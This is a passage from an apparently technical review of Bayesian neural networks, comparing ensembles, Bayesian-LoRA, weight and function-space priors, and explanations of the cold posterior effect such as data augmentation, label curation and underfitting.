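On the image tasks, ensembles were much more accurate and much better calibrated than single models. Ensembles of BNNs did only slightly better than plain ensembles. Ensembles were generally less confident than single models, and they tended to be underconfident when the single models were already well calibrated, as one would expect from Jordahn and colleagues' results.

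On the text tasks, ensembling barely improved accuracy or calibration. Seligmann and colleagues suspect that the members start so close together that they all reach the same solution, so averaging them doesn't help. This can't be the whole explanation, because the convolutional networks also started from a shared checkpoint, with only their last layers initialised differently, and ensembles of them worked well. Both text tasks used DistilBERT, so the failure may be specific to that model.

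Mean-field variational inference on the last layer gave the most accurate text models, but it was no better calibrated than ordinary fine-tuning and was considerably more overconfident on the product reviews. On one image task, with more than a thousand classes of treated cells, it was much less accurate than ordinary fine-tuning. SWAG was the least confident method on both text tasks, and it was underconfident on the reviews. A Bayesian method can therefore improve accuracy without improving calibration, and no method was best at both.

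Recent work applies Bayesian methods to much larger language models. The usual starting point is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each pretrained weight matrix W and learns a small correction:

W + (α/r) BA

Here B and A are thin matrices, B with r columns and A with r rows, and α is a fixed scale. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million entries, but a correction to it with r = 8 has 65,536 trainable numbers. Fine-tuning on a small dataset often makes a language model overconfident, even if it was reasonably calibrated before.

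*Bayesian-LoRA* (Lin, Guan and colleagues, 2026) replaces LoRA's fixed matrices B and A with random ones. An even smaller random matrix controls each of them, and training fits that matrix's distribution by variational inference. If the distribution shrinks to a point and the remaining noise vanishes, the method becomes a deterministic LoRA update. The average correction in Bayesian-LoRA can represent anything that ordinary LoRA can at the same rank r, so Lin and colleagues expect similar accuracy but different confidence.

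They tested models from 7 to 30 billion parameters on commonsense questions, text prediction and mathematics. They report reductions of up to 84% in ECE and 76% in negative log-likelihood, with competitive accuracy. These are the developers' own best cases, and temperature scaling also greatly reduces an overconfident model's ECE at similar accuracy. Lin and colleagues object that such corrections often work less well when the data change, which is a reasonable argument for testing both methods on shifted data.

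Their training recipe adds another possible cause, label smoothing, which takes a tenth of the target probability from the correct answer and spreads it evenly over all answers. This lowers confidence with or without a posterior. To credit the posterior with the improvement, we would want to see it beat both ordinary LoRA with the same smoothing and a fitted temperature, and a small ensemble of LoRA corrections with the same number of forward passes.

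Training the Bayesian version takes only about 1.2 times as long as training ordinary LoRA and adds 0.42 million parameters. The slowdown is greater at prediction. Ordinary LoRA can merge its correction into W and predict with one forward pass at the original speed, whereas the Bayesian version needs a separate pass for each sampled correction it averages.

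## What the choice of prior changes

Nearly every BNN in these comparisons used the same prior, an independent zero-mean Gaussian on each weight. This prior substantially hurt performance on corrupted images, so a poor result for a BNN may reflect a poor prior rather than a fault in Bayesian averaging.

### From weights to functions

A prior over a network's weights, together with its architecture, determines a prior over functions. Sampling weights and looking at the resulting networks' predictions shows which functions are likely under the function prior.

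Suppose a fully connected network for MNIST digits has 784 input pixels, two hidden layers of 100 rectified linear units and ten output logits, and every weight has a Gaussian prior with variance 1. Each unit's input is a sum of weights times values, so its variance is the number of terms times the mean square of the values. MNIST pixels have a mean square of about 0.1, so inputs to the first hidden layer have a variance of about 78. Rectification sets negative inputs to zero, which halves the mean square to 39. The second hidden layer multiplies this by 100 and halves it again. The output layer multiplies it by another 100, so the logits have a variance of about 196,000, or a standard deviation of about 440.

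Under a standard Gaussian prior, activations grow from layer to layer, so almost every network drawn from the prior gives one class a probability close to 1 on almost every image, before any training. Using the He variance, named after a common rule for initialising networks, cancels this growth. It gives each weight variance 2/n, where n is the number of inputs to its unit. The logits then have a standard deviation of about 0.45, and the top class typically gets a probability near 0.2.

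In very wide networks of this kind without bias terms, the values of the same logit for two images with no bright pixels in common have a correlation of 0.49 after two hidden layers and 0.87 after ten, whatever the prior variance. A deep network drawn from the prior therefore tends to put most images in the same class. Averaged over many draws, every class still gets a probability of 0.1 on every image, so the average prediction looks like ignorance and doesn't show that individual networks tend to favour one class.

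An odd prior need not lead to an odd posterior, because training data quickly rule out networks that put every digit in one class. *Can a Confident Prior Replace a Cold Posterior?* tested this with a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10. The width of a Gaussian prior completely determined the confidence of networks drawn from the prior but had almost no effect on confidence after training. At T = 1, posterior confidence was low for every width.

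This result is hard to reconcile with Izmailov and colleagues' explanation of why prior width had little effect on their BNNs. They argued that a wide prior produces very confident posterior samples whose errors average out. The two studies used different samplers, and the 2024 study's main accuracy experiments used data augmentation, which Izmailov and colleagues left out. Both studies found that prior width has little effect on predictions for familiar images, but they differ on the reason.

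### Looking for a prior in trained weights

In *Bayesian Neural Network Priors Revisited*, Fortuin, Ober and colleagues (2021) trained networks by SGD without weight decay, so that no prior assumption would shape the result, and inspected the weights. They reasoned that if trained weights look nothing like draws from a Gaussian, a Gaussian prior gives too little probability to the weight settings that work.

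In a fully connected network on MNIST, the weights had much heavier tails than a Gaussian, meaning more very large values, and a Laplace distribution fitted them reasonably well. The Laplace density falls off as exp(−|w|/b), where b sets its width, while the Gaussian falls off as exp(−w²/(2σ²)). The network in the example above has 89,400 weights, not counting biases. Under a Gaussian prior, we would expect about 6 of them to lie more than four standard deviations from zero, compared with about 310 under a Laplace prior and about 550 under a Student-t prior with three degrees of freedom, the other heavy-tailed prior tested.

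Convolutional networks also had heavy-tailed weights, though in a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10 this was true mainly of the early layers, and weights in the later layers were close to Gaussian. The more distinctive feature of convolutional networks was spatial correlation, meaning that neighbouring weights in a 3 × 3 filter tended to have similar values. In the ResNet, this correlation appeared in every layer and was stronger in later ones.

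Fortuin and colleagues built a correlated Gaussian prior to match. Two weights in the same filter, at distance d on the grid, have covariance

σ² exp(−d/λ)

with σ = λ = 1, and weights in different filters are independent. Direct neighbours then have a correlation of 0.37 and opposite corners 0.06. The effect on functions is easiest to see from a filter's response to two patterns. For a uniformly bright patch, the response has variance 25.3, compared with 9 for independent weights. For a checkerboard of +1 and −1, it has variance 4.2, again compared with 9. The correlated prior thus favours filters that respond to smooth patches over filters that respond to pixel-level noise. This resembles the EmpCov prior, which Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues designed for corrupted images, although Fortuin and colleagues did not test theirs on such images.

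Choosing a prior by looking at trained weights uses the data twice, which risks overfitting. Fortuin and colleagues reply that they took only the distribution's general shape from the trained weights and that BNNs usually underfit anyway.

### Sampling with four priors

They then compared BNNs with Gaussian, Laplace, Student-t and, for convolutional networks, correlated Gaussian priors. They sampled the weights with a form of stochastic-gradient MCMC that ran for 60 cycles of 45 epochs. In each cycle the learning rate fell from 0.01 to zero, and the sampler added noise only in the last 15 epochs. It saved the weights after each of the last five epochs, which gave 300 samples, and the researchers discarded the first 50. They ran five such chains for every combination of prior, network, dataset and temperature. The remaining 250 samples come from 50 cycles, and samples from the same cycle are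 probably similar, so each average likely contains fewer than 250 distinct networks.

The chains agreed well on MNIST and on FashionMNIST, a similar dataset of clothing images. R̂ for the loss was at most 1.009, below the strict modern threshold of 1.01. On CIFAR-10 it reached 1.125, or 1.066 with augmentation, and R̂ for the log prior reached 1.404. The CIFAR-10 results therefore describe the sampler's output more reliably than they describe the exact posterior.

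Fortuin and colleagues report that chains mixed best with the correlated prior and treat this as evidence in its favour, since a posterior close to a good prior should be easy to sample. Their figures only partly support the claim about mixing. With augmentation, which the main CIFAR-10 experiments used, the correlated prior had the highest R̂ of the four priors for the loss, indicating the worst mixing, but the lowest for the log prior.

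### Results by architecture

| Network and data | Error and log-likelihood | Calibration | OOD detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | Heavy tails better, except Student-t at low T | Heavy tails worse | Roughly equal |
| Fully connected, FashionMNIST | Heavy tails better | Heavy tails better | Heavy tails worse |
| Small convolutional, MNIST | Both Gaussians mostly better | Both Gaussians mostly better | Both Gaussians mostly better |
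| Small convolutional, FashionMNIST | Both Gaussians mostly better | Both Gaussians not better | Both Gaussians mostly better |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | Correlated Gaussian generally best, mainly at low T | Correlated Gaussian clearly best at low T | Correlated Gaussian clearly best at low T |

In fully connected networks at T = 1, heavy-tailed priors considerably improved error and log-likelihood but did not consistently improve either calibration or OOD detection. Choosing the prior by log-likelihood would have led to worse calibration on MNIST and worse OOD detection on FashionMNIST.

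The trained weights of the small convolutional networks were heavy-tailed, but heavy-tailed priors mostly did worse than Gaussian ones. The priors performed almost alike at T = 1 and differed more as the temperature fell. The distribution of SGD-trained weights is therefore useful for finding candidate priors, but it does not reliably show which one will give the best predictions.

The prior also changed how the networks responded to the temperature T. With a Gaussian prior, fully connected networks had lower error and better log-likelihood at T below 1. With heavy-tailed priors, this cold posterior effect disappeared or reversed, and T above 1 did not help either, so T = 1 was about right. In the ResNet, the correlated prior made the effect slightly stronger because its advantage was largest at low temperatures. Fortuin and colleagues suggest that the ResNet overfits at low temperatures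 and that the correlated prior limits this. Without data augmentation, the effect almost vanished in the ResNet under all of the priors.

Cooling improved calibration on FashionMNIST but worsened it on MNIST and, for the ResNet, on CIFAR-10. It worsened OOD detection in the small convolutional networks and in fully connected networks with a Gaussian prior, but improved it in the ResNet. No single temperature was best for all the measures.

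Comparisons between priors are hard to interpret at low T because Fortuin and colleagues temper the whole posterior, including the prior. At T = 0.1, tempering raises the prior density to the tenth power, which turns a Student-t with three degrees of freedom into one with 39, which is almost Gaussian. Its variance is about a quarter of what a Gaussian prior with the same starting variance would have after the same tempering. The Student-t prior therefore becomes narrow and loses its heavy tails, which may be part of the reason it lost its advantage on MNIST at low temperatures.

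The rankings held when the researchers replaced the rectified linear units with other activation functions, used two to four layers, or multiplied or divided the prior variance by four. In a network with three layers of weights, multiplying every variance by four multiplies the logits' standard deviation by eight, so changing the variance this much substantially changes the prior over functions.

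On nine small regression datasets, no prior was best overall. The Student-t had the lowest median error on four, the Gaussian on three and the Laplace on two. R̂ was between 1.5 and 2.5 in these runs, so the sampler explored the posteriors poorly. On CIFAR-10, mean-field variational inference gave similar results with every prior. Apart from calibration, these results were much worse than those from sampling. Fortuin and colleagues suspect that approximating the posterior with independent Gaussians is too restrictive to reflect a change of prior. A study that finds the prior unimportant may therefore have used an approximation that could not show its effect.

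### The SGD baseline

Almost all of these BNNs beat SGD on log-likelihood, calibration and OOD detection. On test error, SGD was often competitive with BNNs that used some of the priors. The BNNs thus improved the predicted probabilities more than the predicted classes.

Fortuin and colleagues do not state how many SGD-trained networks their baseline contains, and nothing in their description suggests an ensemble. The comparison is therefore probably between the average of 250 networks and a single network, so averaging alone could explain much of the gap. For MNIST, they also measured calibration on rotated digits, to test the networks on shifted inputs. These scores are not comparable with an ECE on ordinary test images, because they combine a network's usual miscalibration with its failure to become less confident on rotated digits.

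The main plots leave out SGD's log-likelihood, calibration and OOD scores because they fell outside the plotting range. The differences between priors were therefore small compared with the difference between SGD and a typical BNN.

### Prior width and shape under HMC

Izmailov and colleagues used HMC to test how much the prior matters. They varied the width of a Gaussian prior on CIFAR-10 and IMDB, drawing 40 samples from a single chain for each width. Very narrow priors restricted the networks too much and hurt performance. Very wide priors did less harm, and a broad range of variances worked well. HMC outperformed the SGD-trained network at every width they tried, though this again compares an average of 40 networks with a single network.

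They also compared three shapes of prior on IMDB, with 80 samples from one chain for each.

| Prior | Accuracy | ECE | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.866 | 0.029 | −0.311 |
| Mixture of two Gaussians | 0.863 | 0.025 | −0.317 |
| Logistic | 0.869 | 0.024 | −0.304 |

The Gaussian and logistic priors had variance 1/40, and the mixture combined two zero-centred Gaussians with variances 1/40 and 1/160. The logistic prior has heavier tails than the Gaussian and scored best on all three measures, which fits Fortuin and colleagues' results for fully connected networks. However, the mixture had the worst log-likelihood, even though it also has heavier tails than a single Gaussian of the same overall variance.

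All these differences are small. The best and worst log-likelihoods correspond to geometric mean probabilities of 0.738 and 0.728 for the correct label. The accuracies span 0.6 percentage points, and the sampling error in a single accuracy is about 0.2 points on IMDB's standard test set of 25,000 reviews. Each prior was run with one chain, so we can't tell how much the scores would vary between runs.

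Izmailov and colleagues conclude that the architecture affects the prior over functions more than the weight prior does. This is plausible, because the same Gaussian produces very different networks at different widths and depths, as the first half of this chapter's arithmetic shows. Their experiments on priors do not test the conclusion directly, because they held the architecture fixed and changed only the prior.

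### How far the two studies disagree

Fortuin and colleagues say Gaussian priors are often suboptimal, while Izmailov and colleagues see no strong evidence that they are particularly bad. Most of the disagreement disappears at T = 1, where Fortuin and colleagues' small convolutional networks performed almost the same under every prior and the correlated prior improved the ResNet only slightly. The clear exception is fully connected networks, but Izmailov and colleagues did not compare prior shapes for these networks on classification tasks.

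For convolutional networks at T = 1, changing the weight prior is unlikely to alter the comparison with SGD on in-distribution images. Heavy-tailed priors are worth trying in fully connected networks, but calibration and OOD detection need to be measured separately. The prior matters much more on corrupted images, as the EmpCov results showed.

Later work extends both findings to reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error. In *Priors Matter*, van der Vaart, Yorke-Smith and Spaan (2025) inspected fully connected networks that estimate the long-run reward of each action. Across 18 environments, the weights of a hidden layer were again heavy-tailed and close to a Laplace distribution. They report better performance with a Laplace prior than with a Gaussian, and better still with a prior fitted, layer by layer, to weights from other tasks. They measured reward, so their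 results support the heavy-tailed prior but do not show that it improves calibration.

*Know What You Don't Flow* (2026) varied the width of a Gaussian prior over six orders of magnitude in a small test problem, and the learned uncertainty stayed roughly constant. This is only modest evidence that uncertainty is insensitive to the prior, because the model estimates a probability density and does not classify images.

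### Priors placed on functions

If it is hard to form beliefs about weights, one can put the prior on the function instead. The usual tool is a Gaussian process, which gives the function's values at any finite set of inputs a joint Gaussian distribution. A kernel k(x, x′) specifies the covariance between the values at x and x′. With the kernel exp(−(x − x′)²/2), values at inputs 0.5 apart have a correlation of 0.88, and values at inputs 3 apart have a correlation of 0.01. Smooth functions are therefore more likely under this prior, and knowing the function's value at one input gives almost no information about its values at distant inputs.

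To apply this to a neural network, researchers choose a *measurement set* of m inputs, as *Simulation Priors for Data-Efficient Deep Learning* (2025) explains, and work with the network's outputs h at those inputs. If K is the matrix of kernel values between them, the log density of a zero-mean Gaussian process at h is

−½ hᵀK⁻¹h + constant

For two inputs 0.5 apart, the prior assigns a penalty of 0.53 to outputs of 1 and 1, and a penalty of 8.5 to outputs of 1 and −1. It therefore penalises rough functions directly, without requiring anyone to work out which weights would produce them.

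The method gives no direct control over the function away from the measurement set, so the choice of inputs matters. *Function-Space Priors for Bayesian Neural ODEs with Application to Vessel Trajectory Prediction* (2026), which models the paths of ships, recommends choosing points that ships typically pass through, with extra points near turns and changes of speed. It also keeps an ordinary penalty on the weights alongside the function-space penalty. Choosing inputs is much harder for photographs, because a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, distance between pixel values is a poor measure of similarity, and nobody knows in advance which unfamiliar images the network will encounter.

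Other researchers keep a weight prior but adjust it to produce the functions they want. *Hi-fi functional priors by learning activations* (2025) adjusts both the weight prior and the activation functions until networks drawn from the prior behave like a chosen Gaussian process, and reports that one wide, shallow network is enough. *Pretrained Joint Predictions for Scalable Batch Bayesian Optimization of Molecular Designs* (2025) pretrains a separate prior network to imitate samples from a reference process. It also cites evidence that ensemble-based BNNs are particularly sensitive to their weight-prior settings, so the HMC result on prior width may not hold for every approximate method.

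*laplax* (2025), a software library for Laplace approximations, includes a method from Cinquin and colleagues (2024) that places a Gaussian process prior on the network's function. According to the library's documentation, this method gives well-calibrated epistemic uncertainty when prior knowledge is available. Such knowledge is often available in scientific modelling, where a researcher may know that a quantity is periodic, but it is much harder to obtain for photographs of cats and dogs.

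For classifiers, one thing people often do know is that the labels are clean. *Can a Confident Prior Replace a Cold Posterior?* encodes this with a prior on the predicted probabilities ŷ₁, …, ŷ_K at each training image. It starts from the Dirichlet distribution, whose log density is

(α − 1) Σₖ log ŷₖ + constant

When α is below 1, the Dirichlet prior gives higher density to predictions with some very small probabilities. With ten classes and α = 0.8, a prediction of 0.991 for one class and 0.001 for each of the others has about 2,500 times the density of a uniform prediction. The density grows without limit as any probability approaches zero, so applying it directly to weights gives an invalid posterior. DirClip fixes this by replacing any log ŷₖ below a cutoff, such as −10, with the cutoff.

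On CIFAR-10 with augmentation, lowering α from 1 raised a ResNet-20's test accuracy at T = 1 from 89% to almost 94%, nearly matching a cold posterior. No change in the width or tails of a weight prior had nearly as large an effect on that kind of network at T = 1. But when α was below 0.8, chains started from random weights fell to 10% accuracy, because the prior pushes each prediction towards the nearest class whether or not it is correct. Chains started from a network that already classified every training image correctly avoided this problem.

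Accuracy rose, but predicted probabilities reached the cutoff, which lowered the test log-likelihood when the researchers averaged only a few samples. The Dirichlet density is also higher when some classes have tiny probabilities, even if the prediction is not confident. For example, with three classes and α = 0.01, the density is about 300 times as high when two classes evenly split almost all the probability as when one class gets 99%.

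### Priors learned from earlier training

Pretraining is another source of prior knowledge. Ordinary fine-tuning uses pretrained weights only as a starting point, and the prior, if there is one, still favours weights near zero. *Pre-Train Your Loss* (Shwartz-Ziv, Goldblum and colleagues, 2022) instead uses the result of pretraining as the prior.

The prior was built from a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet photographs without labels. A Gaussian with mean μ and covariance Σ was fitted to the weights around the pretrained solution using SWAG. The prior for the new task was N(μ, λΣ), with λ of at least 1 chosen on held-out data, and any newly added layers had a zero-mean Gaussian prior. The factor λ is needed because certainty about the best weights for ImageNet doesn't imply certainty about the best weights for another task. Accuracy suffered much more when λ was too small than when it was too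 large.

Both the mean and the covariance Σ of the prior contributed. Replacing Σ with a multiple of the identity matrix consistently lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10, moving the weights along the main directions of Σ raised the test loss much less than moving them in random directions, so weight changes that did little harm on the pretraining task also did little harm on the new one.

Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues then compared five approaches across several image datasets and training set sizes. In general, accuracy ranked them in this order:

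1. BNN with the learned prior
2. SGD with the learned prior
3. SGD from pretrained weights
4. BNN with a zero-mean prior
5. SGD with a zero-mean prior

SGD with the learned prior beat ordinary fine-tuning, so much of the gain came from the prior rather than from averaging. Averaging usually improved results further, and it helped more with the learned prior than with the zero-mean one. The BNN averaged ten samples and clearly beat an ensemble of ten fine-tuned networks, which all started from the same weights and made similar predictions. Learning the prior takes about as much computation as 30 epochs of pretraining, and researchers can reuse the prior for other tasks. Sampling took about five times as much training as ordinary fine-tuning.

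The BNN with the learned prior also had the best log-likelihood on CIFAR-10 and was the best calibrated in plots of accuracy against confidence. The zero-mean BNN was less accurate than ordinary fine-tuning but had a better log-likelihood, so fine-tuning must have produced badly miscalibrated probabilities. The main comparison does not include a fine-tuned network with temperature scaling, which might have removed much of that miscalibration.

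A prior should matter most when training data are scarce, because each image adds a factor to the likelihood while the prior stays the same. But Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues found the learned prior most valuable at intermediate sizes, with the gap between methods narrowing as the data grew. Raina and Schmah (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*, trained on at most 5,000 images from MNIST or CIFAR-10 and found that Bayesian OOD scores beat the corresponding scores from single networks. They point to prior information as a reason to use BNNs on small datasets, but averaging over networks could produce the same advantage. Separating the two effects would require comparing several priors, each with the same number of samples, and an SGD ensemble of equal size.

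## What the posterior temperature changes

In the 2021 HMC experiments, BNNs had better log-likelihoods than SGD-trained networks at T = 1. A year earlier, Wenzel and colleagues had found that closely related BNNs did worse than a single SGD-trained network at T = 1 on CIFAR-10 and IMDB, but better when T was lowered. How to interpret a poor BNN score depends on which account is right, because the cause could be the model's assumptions or only the sampler.

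### The cold posterior effect

Wenzel and colleagues started from two example networks in the Keras library. One was a ResNet-20 with batch normalization, trained on randomly flipped and shifted CIFAR-10 images. The other, which combined convolutional and recurrent layers, was trained on 20,000 IMDB reviews and tested on 25,000 others. Every weight had a Gaussian prior with variance 1. On CIFAR-10, the sampler ran for 1,500 epochs. After the first 150, it saved one network at the end of each 50-epoch cycle, which gave 27 networks to average. The SGD baseline trained for 200 epochs and reached 92.22% accuracy.

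On CIFAR-10, accuracy and log-likelihood improved clearly once T fell below about 0.1. They stayed better than at T = 1 all the way down to T = 0.0001, where the average also beat the single SGD-trained network. On IMDB, the best temperatures were between about 0.01 and 0.2. Lowering T also improved the Brier score and ECE on both datasets.

The BNN's win over SGD with a cold posterior is less surprising than its loss at T = 1, because in both cases it had the advantage of averaging 27 networks while SGD used one. On IMDB, SGD had an advantage too. It overfitted, so the researchers reported its best test score from any epoch, and choosing that epoch requires the test labels. Neither advantage affects comparisons between temperatures.

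Researchers had used cold posteriors for years, sometimes by accident. Wenzel and colleagues traced one published temperature, 1/√n for n training examples, to a programming mistake. They found another case of accidental tempering at a temperature of 1/√50,000, or about 0.0045. In early 2020 they knew of no published BNN that performed well at T = 1.

### The same question with HMC

Izmailov and colleagues repeated the temperature test on IMDB with HMC, using the same network. They tried T = 10, 3, 1, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.03, and drew 40 samples from a single chain at each temperature after ten burn-in iterations. T = 1 gave the best accuracy and the best log-likelihood. Colder posteriors had a slightly better ECE. At T = 1 the BNN beat both a single SGD-trained network and a deep ensemble on all three measures. (The paper gives the ensemble's size as 50 in one place and 10 in another.)

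The HMC result directly contradicts the 2020 result on one dataset, and HMC is the more trustworthy sampler. The test was small, with one chain per temperature and temperatures about a factor of three apart, so it can't exclude a mild benefit at, say, T = 0.7. But the large benefit reported in 2020 should have shown up. The researchers did not run a comparable HMC test on CIFAR-10, or any HMC test with augmented images.

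### Cooling a posterior with one weight

To see what cooling does, suppose a model has one weight w, with a Gaussian prior of mean zero and variance 1. There are four observations, each equal to w plus Gaussian noise of variance 1, and their average is ȳ. For Gaussians, the inverse variances of the prior and the observations add, so the posterior has inverse variance 1 + 4 = 5.

| | Variance of w | Mean of w |
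|---|---|---|
| T = 1 | 1/5 = 0.2 | 4/5 of ȳ |
| T = 0.1, whole posterior | 1/50 = 0.02 | 4/5 of ȳ |
| T = 0.1, likelihood only | 1/41 ≈ 0.024 | 40/41 of ȳ |

Cooling the whole posterior keeps the same balance between prior and data but makes the distribution ten times more concentrated. Cooling only the likelihood has the effect of counting the four observations as forty, so the prior loses most of its influence.

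The two forms differ most for a weight that the data don't constrain, such as one attached to a pixel that is always black. At T = 0.1, its variance falls from 1 to 0.1 if we cool the whole posterior but stays at 1 if we cool only the likelihood. The smaller variance probably explains why cold sampling helped the small MNIST network on noisy digits. Izmailov and colleagues cooled the whole posterior to T = 0.001, which shrinks the standard deviation of every unused weight by a factor of about 32. Cooling only the likelihood shouldn't bring that benefit. Cooling the whole posterior may also require a very low temperature to help, since Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues saw little improvement on average at T = 0.01.

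### Errors in the sampler

A stochastic-gradient sampler can sample at a higher temperature than the one it is set to. In the one-weight Langevin example from the first section, a step size ε equal to the posterior variance s² doubles the variance of the samples. Setting T = 1 then gives samples at T = 2, and setting T = 0.5 restores the correct posterior. Minibatch noise tends to raise the temperature further. Izmailov and colleagues therefore raise the possibility that a cold posterior effect could be due only to the sampler's temperature being too high.

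Wenzel and colleagues had anticipated the objection and tested it in several ways. They measured the temperature of their simulation. For a posterior at temperature T, the average of w × ∂U/∂w should equal T for each weight, and the momenta should have a known distribution. Both models passed these checks once the sampler used cyclical step sizes and rescaled the weights layer by layer. They also built small networks, with one to three layers of ten hidden units, and generated the data from the prior itself, so that T = 1 had to be best on average. Their sampler agreed closely with HMC, and both did best at T = 1. On the real tasks, the best temperature stayed below 1 at every batch size they tried, which for CIFAR-10 ranged from 32 to 256.

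Too few samples could also hurt T = 1, where individual networks vary most. To check this, they fitted the test loss for S averaged networks with the curve

C(S) ≈ C(∞) + a₁/S + a₂/S²

and read off C(∞), the loss with unlimited samples. On CIFAR-10 at T = 1 it corresponded to a log-likelihood of −0.341, still worse than the cold posteriors.

These checks are good evidence that the sampler behaved correctly in the regions it visited, but weaker evidence that it visited every region it should have, because a chain confined to one region can have the right temperature there. The extrapolation has the same limit, since it predicts only what more samples from the same process would give.

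Later results cast more doubt on the IMDB half of the study. Izmailov and colleagues ran Wenzel and colleagues' public code with its default settings and got an accuracy of 0.855 and a log-likelihood of −0.35 at T = 1, compared with what they give as the originally reported values of 0.81 and −0.45. Together with the HMC result, this makes sampling or its settings the most likely cause of the effect on IMDB.

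Sampling error can't fully explain the effect, because the effect also appears in a model that has no weights to sample. In *Cold Posteriors and Aleatoric Uncertainty*, Adlam, Snoek and Smith (2020) used a Gaussian process classifier whose kernel is the limit of an infinitely wide network with two hidden layers. They sampled its function values with elliptical slice sampling, which uses neither minibatches nor gradient steps. With 45,000 CIFAR-10 training images, temperatures below 1 improved both accuracy and log-likelihood. However, sampling that many function values is itself difficult, and the paper reports no convergence check.

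### Data augmentation and the number of observations

Izmailov and colleagues reproduced the cold posterior effect on CIFAR-10 with the public code and looked for the setting that caused it. They switched augmentation on and off and swapped batch normalization for filter response normalization. For each row of the table, they ran one chain at T = 1 and another at T = 0.1.

| Normalization | Augmentation | Accuracy, T = 1 | Accuracy, T = 0.1 | Log-likelihood, T = 1 | Log-likelihood, T = 0.1 |
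|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch | Yes | 87.46% | 91.12% | −0.376 | −0.282 |
| Filter response | Yes | 85.47% | 89.63% | −0.434 | −0.317 |
| Batch | No | 86.93% | 85.20% | −0.401 | −0.479 |
| Filter response | No | 84.27% | 80.84% | −0.471 | −0.574 |

Cooling helped networks trained with augmentation and hurt those trained without it, whichever normalization they used. The table also shows that augmentation raised the batch-normalized network's accuracy by only half a percentage point at T = 1 but by almost six points at T = 0.1.

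Wenzel and colleagues had run a version of this test themselves, without augmentation or batch normalization. Accuracy was 87.8% at T ≈ 0.02 and 87.1% at T = 1, and the log-likelihoods were indistinguishable at −0.393 and −0.392. They called the result slightly inconclusive and still held that augmentation was not the main cause, partly because the IMDB network used none. That argument is now much weaker because the IMDB result has not held up well.

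Why should augmentation matter? One answer is that it makes the number of observations ambiguous. Suppose a network gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 on a photograph and 0.1 on its mirror image. There are at least three ways to score the pair:

- As one observation, averaging the probabilities, the pair contributes 0.5 to the likelihood.
- As one observation, averaging the log probabilities, it contributes √(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.3.
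- As two observations, it contributes 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09.

A sampler that draws a random version of each image at every step, and still sets n to the number of original photographs, uses the 0.3. Someone who regards the mirror image as separate evidence should square that to get 0.09, which means cooling the likelihood to T = 1/2. The flips and shifts in the CIFAR-10 experiments can produce 2 × 9 × 9 = 162 versions of each photograph. If each were a full observation, T would be about 0.006. But a photograph shifted by one pixel adds almost no new information, so the right count is far below 162, and nobody has a principled way to calculate it. Izmailov and colleagues think some cooling is reasonable with augmentation. Wenzel and colleagues conclude instead that n should stay at the number of photographs, because their analysis treats the averaged log probability as a lower bound on the log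 of the averaged probability.

The ambiguity explains why T = 1 is no longer special with data augmentation, but not the Gaussian process result, which apparently involved no augmented images.

### Labels cleaner than the model expects

Benchmark datasets contain unusually clean labels, because their makers throw out photographs that people find hard to classify. Aitchison argues that this curation changes the likelihood. Suppose S people label each photograph independently, and the makers keep it only if all S agree. If a network gives the label y probability p, the probability that all S people choose y is p^S. The dataset records only one label per photograph, but the correct likelihood is the usual one raised to the power S, which is a tempered likelihood with T = 1/S. With three labellers and p = 0.8, a photograph should contribute a factor of 0.512 to the likelihood instead of 0.8.

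The argument justifies moderate cooling but is weaker for the coldest temperatures in the experiments, since T = 0.01 would require a hundred people to agree on every photograph. Labellers also share habits and make the same mistakes, so a hundred of them provide less evidence than a hundred independent ones.

Adlam and colleagues blame the prior instead. They consider the probability that a second label for a training image, sampled from the model, would differ from the one in the dataset. For a handwritten 7, this probability should be close to zero. Suppose there are two classes and, before training, each logit has an independent Gaussian distribution with variance c. With c = 1, the probability is about 36%. With c = 1,000 it is still 2%, and cooling to T = 0.01 lowers it to about 0.4%. A model that assumes so much label noise need not fit the training labels closely.

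They tested this reasoning on a regression problem with known noise. They drew a function from a Gaussian process, sampled it at 100 points, added noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, and fitted the same process under three assumptions about the noise. With the correct value, T = 1 gave the best log-likelihood. When they assumed a standard deviation of 1, the best T was below 1, and when they assumed 0.01, it was above 1. In this setting, cold posteriors therefore help when the assumed noise is too high. Assuming too little noise produces a *warm* posterior effect, which neural network studies have seldom reported.

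The problem looks worse with more classes. *On Uncertainty, Tempering, and Data Augmentation in Bayesian Classification* (2022) treats the class probabilities of a training image as unknowns with a Dirichlet distribution. If all sets of probabilities are equally plausible at first, one observed label raises the expected probability of its class to 2/(K + 1), where K is the number of classes. For CIFAR-100 that is 2/101, or about 2%, on an image whose label the model has already seen. Tempering the likelihood counts the label 1/T times and changes the figure to

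(1 + 1/T) / (K + 1/T)

At T = 0.01 and K = 100 this is 101/200, just over 50%. The alternative, which the paper calls a noisy Dirichlet model, is to keep T = 1 and change the Dirichlet distribution to give less prior weight to the classes the label rules out. The 2% figure shows only how little a single label can do alone. Real networks do much better because their priors relate images to one another, so the label of one truck helps classify the next.

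In *Can a Confident Prior Replace a Cold Posterior?*, the DirClip prior succeeded at T = 1, which supports the idea that the ordinary posterior is not confident enough about its training labels. But changing the width of a Gaussian prior barely affected a ResNet's confidence after training, so the simplest version of Adlam and colleagues' account, in which the logits simply start out too small, doesn't fit a real network very well.

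### Underfitting

Underfitting can connect these explanations. Zhang (2024), in *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks*, proves that wrong assumptions in the prior or likelihood lead to a cold posterior effect only if the resulting posterior underfits, meaning that its networks could fit the training data better.

A standard identity makes the result plausible. Write λ = 1/T and cool only the likelihood. Then

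d/dλ E[log p(D | w)] = Var[log p(D | w)]

with the expectation and variance taken over the posterior at temperature T. A variance is never negative, so cooling always improves the average fit of the sampled networks to the training data. In the one-weight example with ȳ = 2, the expected sum of squared errors beyond the unavoidable minimum falls from 1.44 at T = 1 to 0.11 at T = 0.1. If the networks already fit about as well as they can, there is almost nothing left for cooling to improve.

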